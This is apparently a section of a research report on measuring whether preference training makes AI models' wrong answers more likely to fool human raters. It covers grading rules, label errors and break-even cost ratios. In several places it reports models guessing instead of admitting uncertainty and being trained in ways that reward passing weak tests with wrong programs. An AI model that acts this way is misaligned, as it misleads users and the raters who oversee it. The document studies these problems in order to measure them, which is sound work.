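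### All-or-nothing, claim-by-claim and graded scoring

All-or-nothing grading works well for short answers, and for programs that are useless if they fail in rare cases, but it penalizes long answers. Suppose each claim in an answer has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with 10 claims then has an 82% chance of being entirely true, and one with 30 claims has a 55% chance. If preference training lengthened answers from 10 claims to 30, the share of answers graded correct would drop by 27 percentage points, even though each claim was as reliable as before.

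*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) counts a long answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, but adds that it would be natural to consider how many it contains. Grading each claim separately does this. The rates c, t and f then describe claims instead of answers, so raters also have to judge each claim. The drawback is that an answer with many trivial true claims can have a low share of false claims even if one of them is a serious error.

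A graded score rates the whole answer on a scale. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compares graders that mark answers correct or incorrect, choose among five levels from 0 to 1, or give any score in that range. Under one set of its instructions, a false claim scores lower than an omission of the same fact, so an incomplete answer can score higher than a complete one with a mistake in it.

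A graded score needs a threshold before an analyst can use it in the two-by-two table. Suppose the 1,000 questions of the original running example are programming problems, and "correct" means passing every test. Of the initial model's 500 wrong programs, 40 pass at least 90% of the tests, and raters approved 30 of those. Of the trained model's 400 wrong programs, 60 pass at least 90%, and raters approved 50. Lowering the threshold to 90% changes the counts as follows:

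| | All tests | At least 90% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct and approved** | 400 → 510 | 430 → 560 |
| **Wrong and approved** | 200 → 240 | 170 → 190 |
| **All approved** | 600 → 750 | 600 → 750 |
| **f** | 40.0% → 60.0% | 37.0% → 55.9% |

Approval stays the same, because the threshold affects only which answers count as correct. But the rise in undetected errors shrinks from 4 points to 2, and the rise in approved correct answers grows from 11 points to 13. Rejected near misses also move from caught errors to wrongly rejected correct answers.

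Of the two programs described earlier, the initial model's passed 58.3% of the tests and the other passed 26.8%. Under a 50% threshold, the initial model's program would count as correct, and the rater who found its bug and rejected it would count as mistaken. Few people would want that result, but a 90% threshold can also produce it if a program with a bug passes at least 90% of the tests.

### When the rater is unsure

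A rater's "unsure" raises the same problem on the other side of the table. Wen and colleagues counted it as not approved. Suppose raters judge 100 wrong answers from each model, with these verdicts:

| | Approved | Unsure | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Initial model** | 41 | 20 | 39 |
| **Trained model** | 60 | 5 | 35 |

If "unsure" counts as rejection, f rises by 19 points, from 41% to 60%. If it counts as approval, f rises by 4 points, from 61% to 65%. Leaving out the unsure verdicts gives a rise of about 12 points. Most of the change in this example comes from raters who switched from unsure to approval.

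The best way to code an "unsure" verdict depends on what people do when in doubt. The verdict is closer to rejection if they look for another source, and closer to approval if they use the answer anyway. A study can ask raters which they would do, or report the unsure verdicts in a separate column.

Automatic graders can be unsure as well. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, adds an "unknown" grade for cases where the grader can't tell whether an answer matches the reference. This is doubt about the ground truth, so it should stay separate from the rater's doubt and from the model's. (Reference labels can also be mistaken, which is a separate problem.)

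### Do trained models decline less often?

Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that tuned models often replaced refusals with wrong answers. They tested 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on arithmetic, anagrams, geography, science questions and text-editing tasks. They compared raw models, which had only learned to predict text, with models tuned on instructions, human feedback or both. The tuned models gave more correct answers, but a much larger share of their other answers were wrong rather than avoidant. Avoidance had almost disappeared in GPT-4, and it rarely increased much on harder questions.

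Zhou and colleagues counted any output that didn't answer the question as avoidant, including the irrelevant text that raw models often produced, so some of the avoidance that tuned models lost had little value. When tuned models did avoid a question, they were more likely to say that they didn't know. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because the GPT models differed in more than their tuning and the tuned BLOOM models had no training on human feedback. The LLaMA 2 chat models did have that training, and Zhou and colleagues could compare them with raw versions that had the same initial training. The shift from avoidance to errors was weaker in the LLaMA family, but still clear.

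Zhou and colleagues also asked people, most of them not experts, to label outputs as correct, avoidant or incorrect, with an "unsure" option. The dangerous mistake was labeling an incorrect output as correct. Participants did this rarely enough to be safe only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. On hard questions, they overlooked errors even though they could tell that the questions were hard. So human checking did not make up for the decline in avoidant answers.

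Later studies suggest that other kinds of training can have a similar effect. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason step by step made them worse at declining unanswerable questions, even as it made their answers more accurate. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with versions tuned only on instructions and also attributed the problem to reasoning training. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found no steady improvement in larger models or in those with more reinforcement learning. An analyst who sees fewer refusals after a mixed training run therefore can't assume that training on human preferences caused the change.

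Training does not have to reduce refusals. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a correct answer most, a refusal less and an error not at all. With such rewards, standard training methods sometimes produced models that refused every question, so the researchers changed the training objective to prevent this. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, their most cautious model was wrong 8.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% when refusals earned nothing, and it got 3.1 percentage points fewer problems right. A score that counted refusals as wrong would show only the small drop in correct answers.

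Current models vary widely in how often they give a wrong answer when they don't give a fully correct one. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, the rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon is only 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads by 54 to 46 on the net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. These scores imply that Fable is wrong on about 22% of all questions, while Carbon is right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Fable is therefore better if a refusal counts as an error, and Carbon is better if it doesn't.

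### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that evaluations encourage guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both errors and refusals earn nothing, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though possibly less than it gave an answer containing hallucinations.

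Their remedy is to subtract a penalty L for each wrong answer, give zero for "I don't know", and state the rule in the question. A model with probability p of being right can then expect p − (1 − p)L points from answering. This is above zero only if

p > L/(1 + L).

A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

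Results in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues show how much the scoring rule affects which model ranks higher. Without instructions about scoring, o4-mini answered 20.6% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it scores −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. When both models were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy, 21.8% against 20.2%.

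Kalai and colleagues also tested a safeguard on four other models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each model answered twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. This cut errors but lowered ordinary accuracy, in one case from 71% to 61%. When the question included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for errors tested, including zero, where the model chose the better answer instead of declining. These results show that accuracy scores reward guessing, but they don't show how much of the guessing in today's models comes from that incentive. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold.

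Factuality benchmarks now commonly record "not attempted" as a separate outcome, but they score it in different ways. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, reports the share of attempted answers that are correct. It also combines this with overall accuracy in an F-score, the harmonic mean of the two. The FACTS Leaderboard uses accuracy as its main score and reports refusals and accuracy on attempted questions separately. AA-Omniscience's net score is the penalty rule with L = 1, while its hallucination rate divides wrong answers by all answers that aren't fully correct. The refusal example gives these results:

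| Score | Initial model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| **Correct, out of attempted** | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| **F-score** | 51.3% | 57.8% |
| **Net score** | 5 | 24 |
| **Hallucination rate** | 90.0% | 58.3% |

Every score improves, but accuracy rises by only 2 points, while the net score rises by 19. None of the scores uses rater judgments, so the rise in f from 40% to 50% does not appear in any of them.

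Each score also has a weakness. A model that answers one question correctly and declines the rest gets 100% of its attempted answers right. A model that declines every question gets a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested. Combining scores into an overall ranking requires another choice of weights. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, Artificial Analysis's overall index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations.

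### Fixing the rule before seeing the ratings

Because the coding can reverse a result, researchers should choose it before they see any ratings. The written rule should define each class, cover hard cases like those above, set the threshold for any graded score, and specify how to treat "unsure" verdicts. The people who apply it shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or whether a rater approved it. Otherwise they may be more forgiving of near misses from the model they expect to do better.

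The study should then publish the counts for every combination of class and verdict, so readers can recode them. For the refusal example, this means six counts per model, or nine with a column for "unsure". Partly correct answers add another row.

A report should also give the main results under each reasonable coding. In the refusal example, f rises by 8 to 10 points under every coding, but the undetected-error share rises by 3 points if refusals count as wrong and falls by 4 if they are a separate class. Readers who saw only the 3-point rise would conclude that raters now accept more false statements, when they accept fewer.

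## Errors in the ground truth

Even with a careful grading rule, some reference labels will be wrong. The correctness rate (c), the true-positive rate (t) and the false-positive rate (f) all depend on those labels. Label errors can create a trend in f where none exists, and collecting more data doesn't remove the problem. A false trend is most likely when the model is already accurate.

### Correct answers marked wrong

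Suppose a share g of the answers marked wrong are in fact correct. Raters approve a fraction t of those and a fraction f of the real errors, so an analyst measures

measured f = (1 − g)f + gt.

If t is higher than f, the measured rate is too high. The size of the error depends on how good the model is. If the labels mark a share m of correct answers as wrong, and make no mistakes in the other direction, then

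g = mc/(1 − c + mc).

As a model improves, it makes fewer real errors, but the ground truth still marks some of its correct answers wrong, so these mislabeled answers make up a larger share of its apparent errors. Once the model's true error rate has fallen to about m, the rate at which correct answers are mislabeled, half of its apparent errors are correct answers.

Take 10,000 questions, with m = 3%, t = 0.90 and f = 0.30 throughout, and let true correctness rise from 90% to 97%:

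| | Initial model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| **Real errors** | 1,000 | 300 |
| **Correct answers marked wrong** | 270 | 291 |
| **Approved, out of all answers marked wrong** | 543 of 1,270 | 352 of 591 |
| **Measured f** | 42.8% | 59.5% |

Measured f rises by 17 points, although the raters haven't changed and wrong answers are no more persuasive. Real undetected errors fell from 300 to 90. The example assumes that raters approve mislabeled answers as often as other correct ones. If the mislabeled answers are mostly on confusing questions, raters may approve fewer of them, which would make the distortion smaller.

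The same 3% has little effect when a model is often wrong. In the original running example, if t and f stayed at their initial values, it would raise measured f by about half a point as correctness rose from 50% to 60%.

Comparing only the questions that both models get wrong removes most of the false trend, because a faulty answer key usually affects both models. Suppose that training makes no correct answer wrong and that both models are marked wrong on every mislabeled question. The comparison then covers 591 questions, on which measured f rises from 57.4% to 59.5%. But the mislabeled questions also make real changes look smaller. If f on the 300 shared real errors rose from 30% to 50%, measured f would rise by 12 points instead of 20.

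### How many apparent errors are real

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from 15 popular benchmarks. They gave the questions to several leading models, inspected every question that at least one model appeared to get wrong, and corrected faulty labels or removed faulty questions. Across the 14 benchmarks with comparable labels, these faults accounted for 0% to 93% of apparent model errors, and for more than half on eight benchmarks. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, models made an average of 18.8 apparent errors on 300 questions, but only 4.3 remained after cleaning. One SVAMP problem mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the official answer was 2.

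Most of the faults were in the questions, which contradicted themselves or left out something necessary. An answer to such a question may be neither correct nor wrong, so g describes it only loosely. The cleaning also missed any faulty question on which every model agreed with the official answer. Almost every model still made real errors on almost every cleaned benchmark. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so faulty labels probably account for a larger share of current models' apparent errors.

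Selecting questions that models fail makes the problem worse. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that in ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that are difficult for models, about 41% of the labels that a person checked were wrong. Questions in the both-wrong set are selected in a similar way, so their labels need an especially careful check.

### Tests and answer keys that pass wrong answers

Labels can also mark wrong answers as correct, and this hides undetected errors. Suppose the 1,000 questions of the running example are programming problems with weak tests. The tests pass 50 of the initial model's 500 wrong programs, 40 of which raters approve, and 100 of the trained model's 400 wrong programs, 90 of which raters approve:

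| | True counts | Counts using the weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct and approved** | 400 → 510 | 440 → 600 |
| **Wrong and approved** | 200 → 240 | 160 → 150 |
| **f** | 40.0% → 60.0% | 35.6% → 50.0% |

Undetected errors seem to fall by 1 point when they rose by 4. Weak tests could well pass more of the trained model's wrong programs if training rewarded it for passing simple tests, as in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment.

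Weak tests are common. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for half of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix faults in real software. The new tests rejected about one in five of the fixes that had passed. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a typical gap, in which a test for missing data covered only cases where two variables were missing together and therefore passed an incorrect fix.

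Wen and colleagues took their programming problems from APPS, which *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) lists among the datasets whose tests pass many wrong programs. Some of the programs they counted as correct were therefore probably wrong, so their results may understate the number of undetected errors. The effect on the rise in these errors after training is harder to predict.

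Adding tests can cause the opposite error, where correct programs fail. The AlphaCode researchers generated extra tests for their own dataset, CodeContests, by altering existing inputs, and removed problems with too few tests. This cut the estimated rate at which incorrect programs passed from 62% to 4%. But some of the altered inputs broke the rules stated in the problem, and *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that correct programs could fail as a result. Other correct programs failed because the problem allowed several valid outputs and the test accepted only one.

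### Labels that apply a different criterion

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much the labeling instructions matter. A person labeled 900 answers for factual correctness, and seven language models then labeled the same answers. One set of instructions counted an answer as hallucinated if the short reference answer didn't support everything in it, while another counted only contradictions and false claims.

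In this study, GPT-5-mini checked 300 answers from Llama 3 8B for hallucinations. Under the strict instructions, it marked 70 correct answers as hallucinated (false positives) and missed 3 hallucinations. Under the factual instructions, it made 15 false positives and missed 21 hallucinations. The share of answers marked as hallucinated that were correct fell from 35% to 12%. If t were 0.90 and the true f were 0.30, measured f would be 0.51 under the strict instructions and 0.37 under the factual ones, for the same answers and raters.

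The strict instructions penalize correct answers that add true details. When the researchers removed the added material, the share of correct answers marked as hallucinated fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. If preference training makes answers longer, a strict labeler would probably mark more correct answers wrong after training. A stronger labeler doesn't necessarily avoid this. Under the strict instructions, GPT-5.4 marked 110 of the Llama model's correct answers wrong, while Claude Opus 4.7 marked 27 wrong.

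Labels can also cover fewer kinds of error than the raters are asked to find. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) used language models as raters. They planted a false claim in the source passages for each question, had three models answer from the altered passages, and had the same models check the answers against the original passages. The raters had to flag any error, but the label recorded only whether an answer repeated the planted claim.

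A person then reviewed 25 apparent false alarms, in which a judge had flagged an answer that the label cleared, and confirmed none of them. In 22 cases the answer contained a different error, in 2 the label was mistaken, and 1 was unclear. The labels had counted these wrong answers as correct answers turned down, which made t look too low. The reviewer also checked 9 apparent misses, which correspond to undetected errors, and confirmed 6. Because there was only one reviewer and the sample was chosen to explain the disagreements, the audit can't establish the general rate of false alarms. Even in a random sample, finding none in 25 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%.

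Some questions have no single right answer, so a rater who approves a reasonable alternative to the official one hasn't made a mistake. Vendrow and colleagues found problems in up to 30% of questions in the reading benchmarks they checked, largely because there were too many acceptable answers to list. A study can accept several answers or remove such questions for both models before rating begins. Removing them limits the results to questions with clear answers.

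Mistaken labels can also spread into training. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found one reward model that agreed with the wrong label on 78% of the mislabeled items the study had detected, against 38% for comparable models. That model may have learned the benchmark's mistakes. A language model trained on such labels could seem to become more accurate by giving wrong answers.

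### Blind spots that raters and labelers share

When labelers mark wrong answers as correct, the damage depends on whether raters miss the same errors. Suppose a model gives 400 wrong answers, raters approve 240 of them, and labelers mark 40 of the 400 as correct. If the labelers' mistakes are unrelated to the raters', about 24 of those 40 are approved answers, and measured f stays at 60%. If raters approved all 40, measured f is 200/360, or 56%, and the measured number of undetected errors is 200 instead of 240 because it omits the 40 that both groups missed.

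Raters and labelers are likely to make the same mistakes when they use the same methods. A rater who tries a few simple inputs will tend to miss the same bugs as a small set of tests. For factual questions, labelers can write the reference answer before they see any model's answer, so that a persuasive argument can't influence them.

### Rechecking the labels

Rechecking only the approved answers that the labels mark wrong can only lower f, because it can remove undetected errors from the count but never add any. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the US, warned against this kind of selective rechecking in guidance from 2007. In its example, a new test and an imperfect standard agree on 211 of 220 specimens, but both are wrong on 7 of those. Correcting only the disagreements would put the new test's sensitivity at 98%, when it is really 86%. Valid error rates require checking at least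 a sample of the agreements against a reliable reference.

For preference training, a study can recheck every approved answer labeled wrong and an equal number from each of the other three cells, or the whole cell if it is smaller. It should then weight the results by the size of each cell. The reviewers should not see the original label and, like the original labelers, should not know which model wrote an answer or whether the raters approved it. They can record what they find using the categories in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026): the model was wrong, the grader failed to recognize a correct answer, or the question or its reference solution was defective.

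Even this design can miss many errors in a large cell. In the 10,000-question example, reviewers would recheck the trained model's 352 approved answers marked wrong and 352 of its 8,468 approved answers marked correct. If they found no mistakes in the second sample, up to about 0.85% of that cell could still be wrong. That would be 72 hidden undetected errors, compared with the 90 in the example.

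Rechecking also takes a lot of work. Crayton needed 2,400 ratings for two raters to judge 300 cases under four prompts, and estimated that detecting a 10-point difference in error rates would take about 292 relevant cases per group. AI reviewers would cost less, but those in *Hard or Mislabeled?* missed about a third of the wrong labels that a person found.

### Correcting from known error rates

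If a study knows how often the labels are wrong, it can adjust for this with a formula from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. Let s be the share of correct answers that the labels mark correct, and u the share of wrong answers that they mark correct. Measured correctness is then c′ = sc + u(1 − c), so

c = (c′ − u)/(s − u).

Applying the formula separately to approved and rejected answers also corrects t and f, provided the labels are equally reliable in both groups. In the 10,000-question example, s = 0.97 and u = 0. Raters approved 8,820 of the trained model's answers, and 8,468 of those are labeled correct. Dividing 8,468 by 0.97 gives 8,730 correct answers, which leaves 90 undetected errors, the true number.

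Small mistakes in the error rates have large effects. If the analyst assumed that the labels missed 2% of correct answers instead of 3%, the formula would give 179 undetected errors. At 4% it would give −1. Impossible results also occur in practice. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic judge that flagged no defects in a batch where people had confirmed 23, so the formula could only return zero or less.

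The correction is particularly risky when an AI judge labels two models' answers and the analyst assumes its error rates are the same for both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions with an answer key. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Correcting with separate error rates gave a difference of −0.2 points, with an interval from −63.5 to 52.8. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones, so s − u was close to zero and dividing by it magnified every error.

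An alternative called PPI++ starts from each model's accuracy on a hand-labeled sample and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine it. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. Crayton's correction used separate error rates for each prompt, based on 48 responses per prompt. It reduced an apparent effect of 11.3 points to 3.2, but the interval, from −14.6 to 19.7, was too wide to be useful.

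### Bounds for unknown error rates

With several labelers, statisticians can estimate error rates without an answer key, using methods that go back to Dawid and Skene in 1979. These methods usually assume that, for a given true answer, labelers make mistakes independently. Shared blind spots violate that assumption. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that without independence, the data only limit the error rates to a range.

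An upper limit on the share of answers with a wrong label is enough to bound the error in the measured change. If that share is at most e for each model, each undetected-error share is within e of its measured value, and the change between models is within 2e of its measured value. The 4-point rise in the running example is therefore certain to be a rise only if e is below 2%. The rises of roughly 8 to 14 points recovered from Wen and colleagues' results would still be rises with wrong labels on up to about 4% of each model's answers, before allowing for chance. Crayton made a similar calculation, allowing for an error of up to five points in each group, and only one of three comparisons was certain to keep its direction.

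These bounds allow for the worst case, in which the label errors push the two models' results in opposite directions. Rechecking a sample or making a justified assumption about how errors coincide can narrow the bounds. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) derives bounds for tests that repeat at least half of the reference's mistakes. Raters who check programs much as the official tests do may well meet that condition.

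## Weighing added correct answers against added undetected errors

In the running example, training added 110 approved correct answers and 40 undetected errors per 1,000 questions. Whether that makes the trained model better depends on how much harm an undetected error does, which can range from almost none in a quiz answer to a death if the error is in a medication dose.

### A price for an undetected error

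The simplest way to compare the two changes is to set the benefit of an approved correct answer at 1, the harm of an undetected error at k, and the value of any rejected answer at 0. The average value per question is then

ct − k(1 − c)f.

This comes to 0.40 − 0.20k for the initial model and 0.51 − 0.24k for the trained one. The difference is 0.11 − 0.04k, so the trained model is better if k is below 0.11/0.04 = 2.75. In general, the break-even cost ratio is

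k* = Δ(ct)/Δ[(1 − c)f].

For several values of k, the value per 100 questions is:

| k | Initial model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 30 | 39 | +9 |
| **1** | 20 | 27 | +7 |
| **2** | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| **2.75** | −15 | −15 | 0 |
| **5** | −60 | −69 | −9 |
| **10** | −160 | −189 | −29 |

At the break-even point of k = 2.75, both models do more harm than good. The initial model is worth using only if k is below 2, and the trained model only if k is below 2.125. These limits are the odds that an approved answer from each model is correct. People who can do without either model are therefore better off using the trained one when k is below 2.125 and neither when k is above it. The break-even point is relevant when people will use one of the two models anyway.

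Sometimes the comparison doesn't depend on k. In the earlier example with 750 correct answers, approved correct answers rose and undetected errors fell, so the trained model is better for any k. In Wen and colleagues' task-specific reading set-up, the recovered figures show approved correct answers falling and undetected errors rising, so the initial model would be better for any k. In general QA, approved correct answers rose by 0.1 points and undetected errors by 9.3, which gives a break-even ratio of about 0.01, although the sampling error in both figures is large. If training reduces both quantities, the trained model is better only when k is above the break-even ratio.

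### Costs that the simple model leaves out

Rejecting a correct answer also deprives the user of something useful. If that loss is m, the fall from 100 to 90 rejected correct answers adds 0.01m to the gain per question, and the break-even ratio becomes 2.75 + 0.25m. Medical researchers usually don't need this extra term. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) derives the benefit of detecting an illness as the difference between detecting it and missing it. The number of ill patients is fixed, so every extra detection is also one fewer miss. Training changes the number of correct answers, so an analyst has to count accepted and rejected correct answers separately.

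Users who reject an answer may have to look elsewhere, whether or not it was correct. If each rejection does harm h, the fall from 400 rejections to 250 adds a benefit of 0.15h, and the break-even ratio becomes 2.75 + 3.75h. Even a small harm of h = 0.2 raises the ratio to 3.5.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) penalizes unnecessary refusals for the same reason. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses L points and an unnecessary refusal loses C points, a model should answer an answerable question when its chance of being right is at least (L − C)/(1 + L). With L = 9, the threshold is 90% if refusals carry no penalty, as in the rule of Kalai and colleagues, but 70% if C = 2.

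Checking time can raise or lower the break-even ratio. If people spend longer on the trained model's answers, and the extra time per question is worth 0.01 of a correct answer, the ratio falls from 2.75 to 2.5. Wen and colleagues' programming raters took 18 seconds longer per program after training. If a correct program saves an hour, those seconds are worth 0.005 of a correct program, which would lower the ratio in the running example to about 2.6. If people check less because they trust the model, the time they save raises the ratio, but the shorter checks may also cause the added errors. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), a framework for pricing correct outputs, also allows for the cost of an expert's labor in reviewing and repairing the work.

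People catch some undetected errors later, before they do their full harm. Suppose people later catch half of each model's undetected errors, and each caught error has a weight of 0.5. The break-even weight of an error that nobody catches then rises to 5. If people instead catch half of the initial model's undetected errors but only a quarter of the trained model's, errors that nobody catches rise from 100 to 180 per 1,000 questions, and the break-even weight falls to about 1.6.

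Errors also differ in severity. Suppose a serious error does ten times the harm of a minor one, and 20 of the initial model's 200 undetected errors are serious. If 40 of the trained model's 240 are serious, total harm rises from the equivalent of 380 minor errors to 600, and the trained model is better only if a minor error does less than half as much harm as a correct answer does good. If only 10 are serious, total harm falls to 330, and the trained model is better however harmful a minor error is.

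Lei and colleagues try to measure how severe errors are. They showed language models sets of four questions and asked which question would have the most serious consequences if a model failed on it, and which the least serious. From these choices they calculated a severity rating for each of 15,000 questions, half of which a model should refuse to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 67% of the questions and Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 43%. Answering more often helped GPT-5.6 Sol in subjects where errors were minor and hurt it where they were serious. Gemini had the higher overall score, partly because it refused more of the questions it should have refused. The severity ratings are mostly language models' opinions, though the researchers compared some of them with human judgments. Each rating also applies to a question, whatever the wrong answer is, so a dose that is slightly wrong counts the same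 as one that is ten times too high.

### Net benefit in medicine

Doctors have long faced a similar trade-off, because a test that finds ill patients also leads to unnecessary treatment for some healthy ones. Vickers and Elkin proposed a way to weigh the two in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Their method starts from the threshold probability p, the chance of disease at which a patient would just opt for treatment. At that point the expected benefit of treating equals the expected harm, so p × benefit = (1 − p) × harm. The harm of treating a healthy person, relative to the benefit of treating an ill one, is therefore p/(1 − p). With n patients, the net benefit is

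NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p).

This is the value formula above with k = p/(1 − p). *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold, p, is 10%, so the doctor counts the harm of an unnecessary biopsy as one ninth of the benefit of finding a cancer. For a model's answers, k = 2.75 corresponds to a threshold of 73%, which describes someone who would use an answer only if they were at least 73% sure it was correct.

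A decision curve plots net benefit against p and compares the test with treating everyone and treating no one. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that a test beats treating no one exactly when the share of ill people among those it flags is above p. In the running example, 68% of the trained model's approved answers are correct, which again gives the upper limit of k = 2.125. The test beats treating everyone when the share of ill people among those it clears is below p. Of the 250 answers that raters rejected, 90 (36%) were correct, which corresponds to k = 0.56. When k is lower than that, people would do better to accept all of the trained model's answers without checking.

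In a medical decision curve, p also determines which patients count as positive, so a doctor who worries more about unnecessary treatment treats fewer people. But the table for the running example uses the same rater verdicts at every k, although a user with k = 5 should be stricter than one with k = 1. If a study collects confidence ratings that work as probabilities, the analyst can instead count an answer as approved only when the rater's confidence is above k/(1 + k).

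Even specialists disagree about the right threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumor is malignant, for which clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds for advanced surgery ranging from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a doctor would accept up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, and at 40% only 1.5. Vickers and colleagues advise agreeing on a reasonable range of thresholds before comparing models, and consider the case for a model clear only if it has the highest net benefit across that whole range.

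### The net reclassification improvement and its critics

Another medical index, the net reclassification improvement (NRI), adds two kinds of improvement without weighing them. Pencina and colleagues introduced it in 2008 to test whether a new measurement, such as a heart scan, improves predictions of disease. It counts people whom the new prediction moves up or down a risk category:

NRI = [P(up | ill) − P(down | ill)] + [P(down | healthy) − P(up | healthy)].

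"Ill" here includes people who become ill later. With only two categories, the NRI is the change in the true-positive rate minus the change in the false-positive rate. In the running example, it would be 5 − 20 = −15 points. Like balanced accuracy, the NRI does not account for how common wrong answers are, so it leaves out the 100 additional correct answers.

Kerr, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments*, show how misleading the plain sum can be. They used data on 5,878 people to test whether a measure of calcium in the heart's arteries improved predictions of coronary disease. With a 10% risk as the cut-off, the net reclassification index (NRI) was +0.164, the sum of +0.191 for people who developed the disease and −0.027 for those who didn't. But only about 3.6% of people developed it within five years. Weighting the two parts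 by the size of each group gives −0.020, so adding the calcium measure moved more people into the wrong category than into the right one.

Accounting for group size isn't enough either. Per 1,000 people, Kerr and colleagues' figures imply about 7 more correct warnings and 26 more false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, a false alarm does a ninth as much harm as a correct warning does good, so the net benefit is positive again, at 7 − 26/9, or about 4 extra correct warnings.

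Kerr and colleagues conclude that studies should report the two parts of the net reclassification improvement (NRI) separately, because they have different consequences. If only one number is reported, they prefer the change in net benefit, which is also what a version of the NRI weighted by the consequences of each error measures. Van Calster and colleagues call the NRI invalid, because a model with the wrong probabilities can score higher than one with the right probabilities. Many researchers have used it uncritically. *A methodology review on the incremental prognostic value of computed tomography biomarkers* found that studies often left out the separate parts, and that about two thirds drew strong conclusions from the NRI.

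### Break-even prices in minutes and dollars

Lijo applies the break-even idea to claims that AI saves time. The "break-even defect cost" is the number of minutes saved per task divided by the number of extra undetected errors per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 18/0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with later.

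The idea comes from health economics, where the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio divides a treatment's extra cost by its extra health benefit. Decision-makers compare this ratio with the most they are willing to pay for a unit of benefit. Lijo replaces money with minutes and health benefit with undetected errors. He declines to set how many minutes an error is worth because a wrong figure in a board memo and a wrong color on a slide have very different consequences.

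One of Lijo's examples is an experiment in which consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time, so using it was worthwhile only if finding and fixing each additional wrong answer took less than 6.8/0.139, or about 49 minutes. A third group, which also had an overview of how to write prompts, was faster still but right only 60.0% of the time, which lowered the limit to about 47 minutes. Both limits are not much longer than the time consultants took to do the whole task without AI.

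The ratio for preference training uses a different unit, the benefit of one approved correct answer. If such an answer saves 20 minutes, the break-even ratio of 2.75 corresponds to 55 minutes lost per undetected error.

In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) used dollar costs to compare models trained to reason step by step with cheaper, faster models that made more errors on difficult mathematics problems. If waiting cost nothing, the reasoning models were the better choice once an error cost more than about $0.20, although the figure in the paper's abstract is $0.01. If waiting cost $10 a minute, that threshold rose to about $100. The models are now old, but the example shows how much leaving out one cost can change a break-even price.

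### Publishing the ratio with an interval

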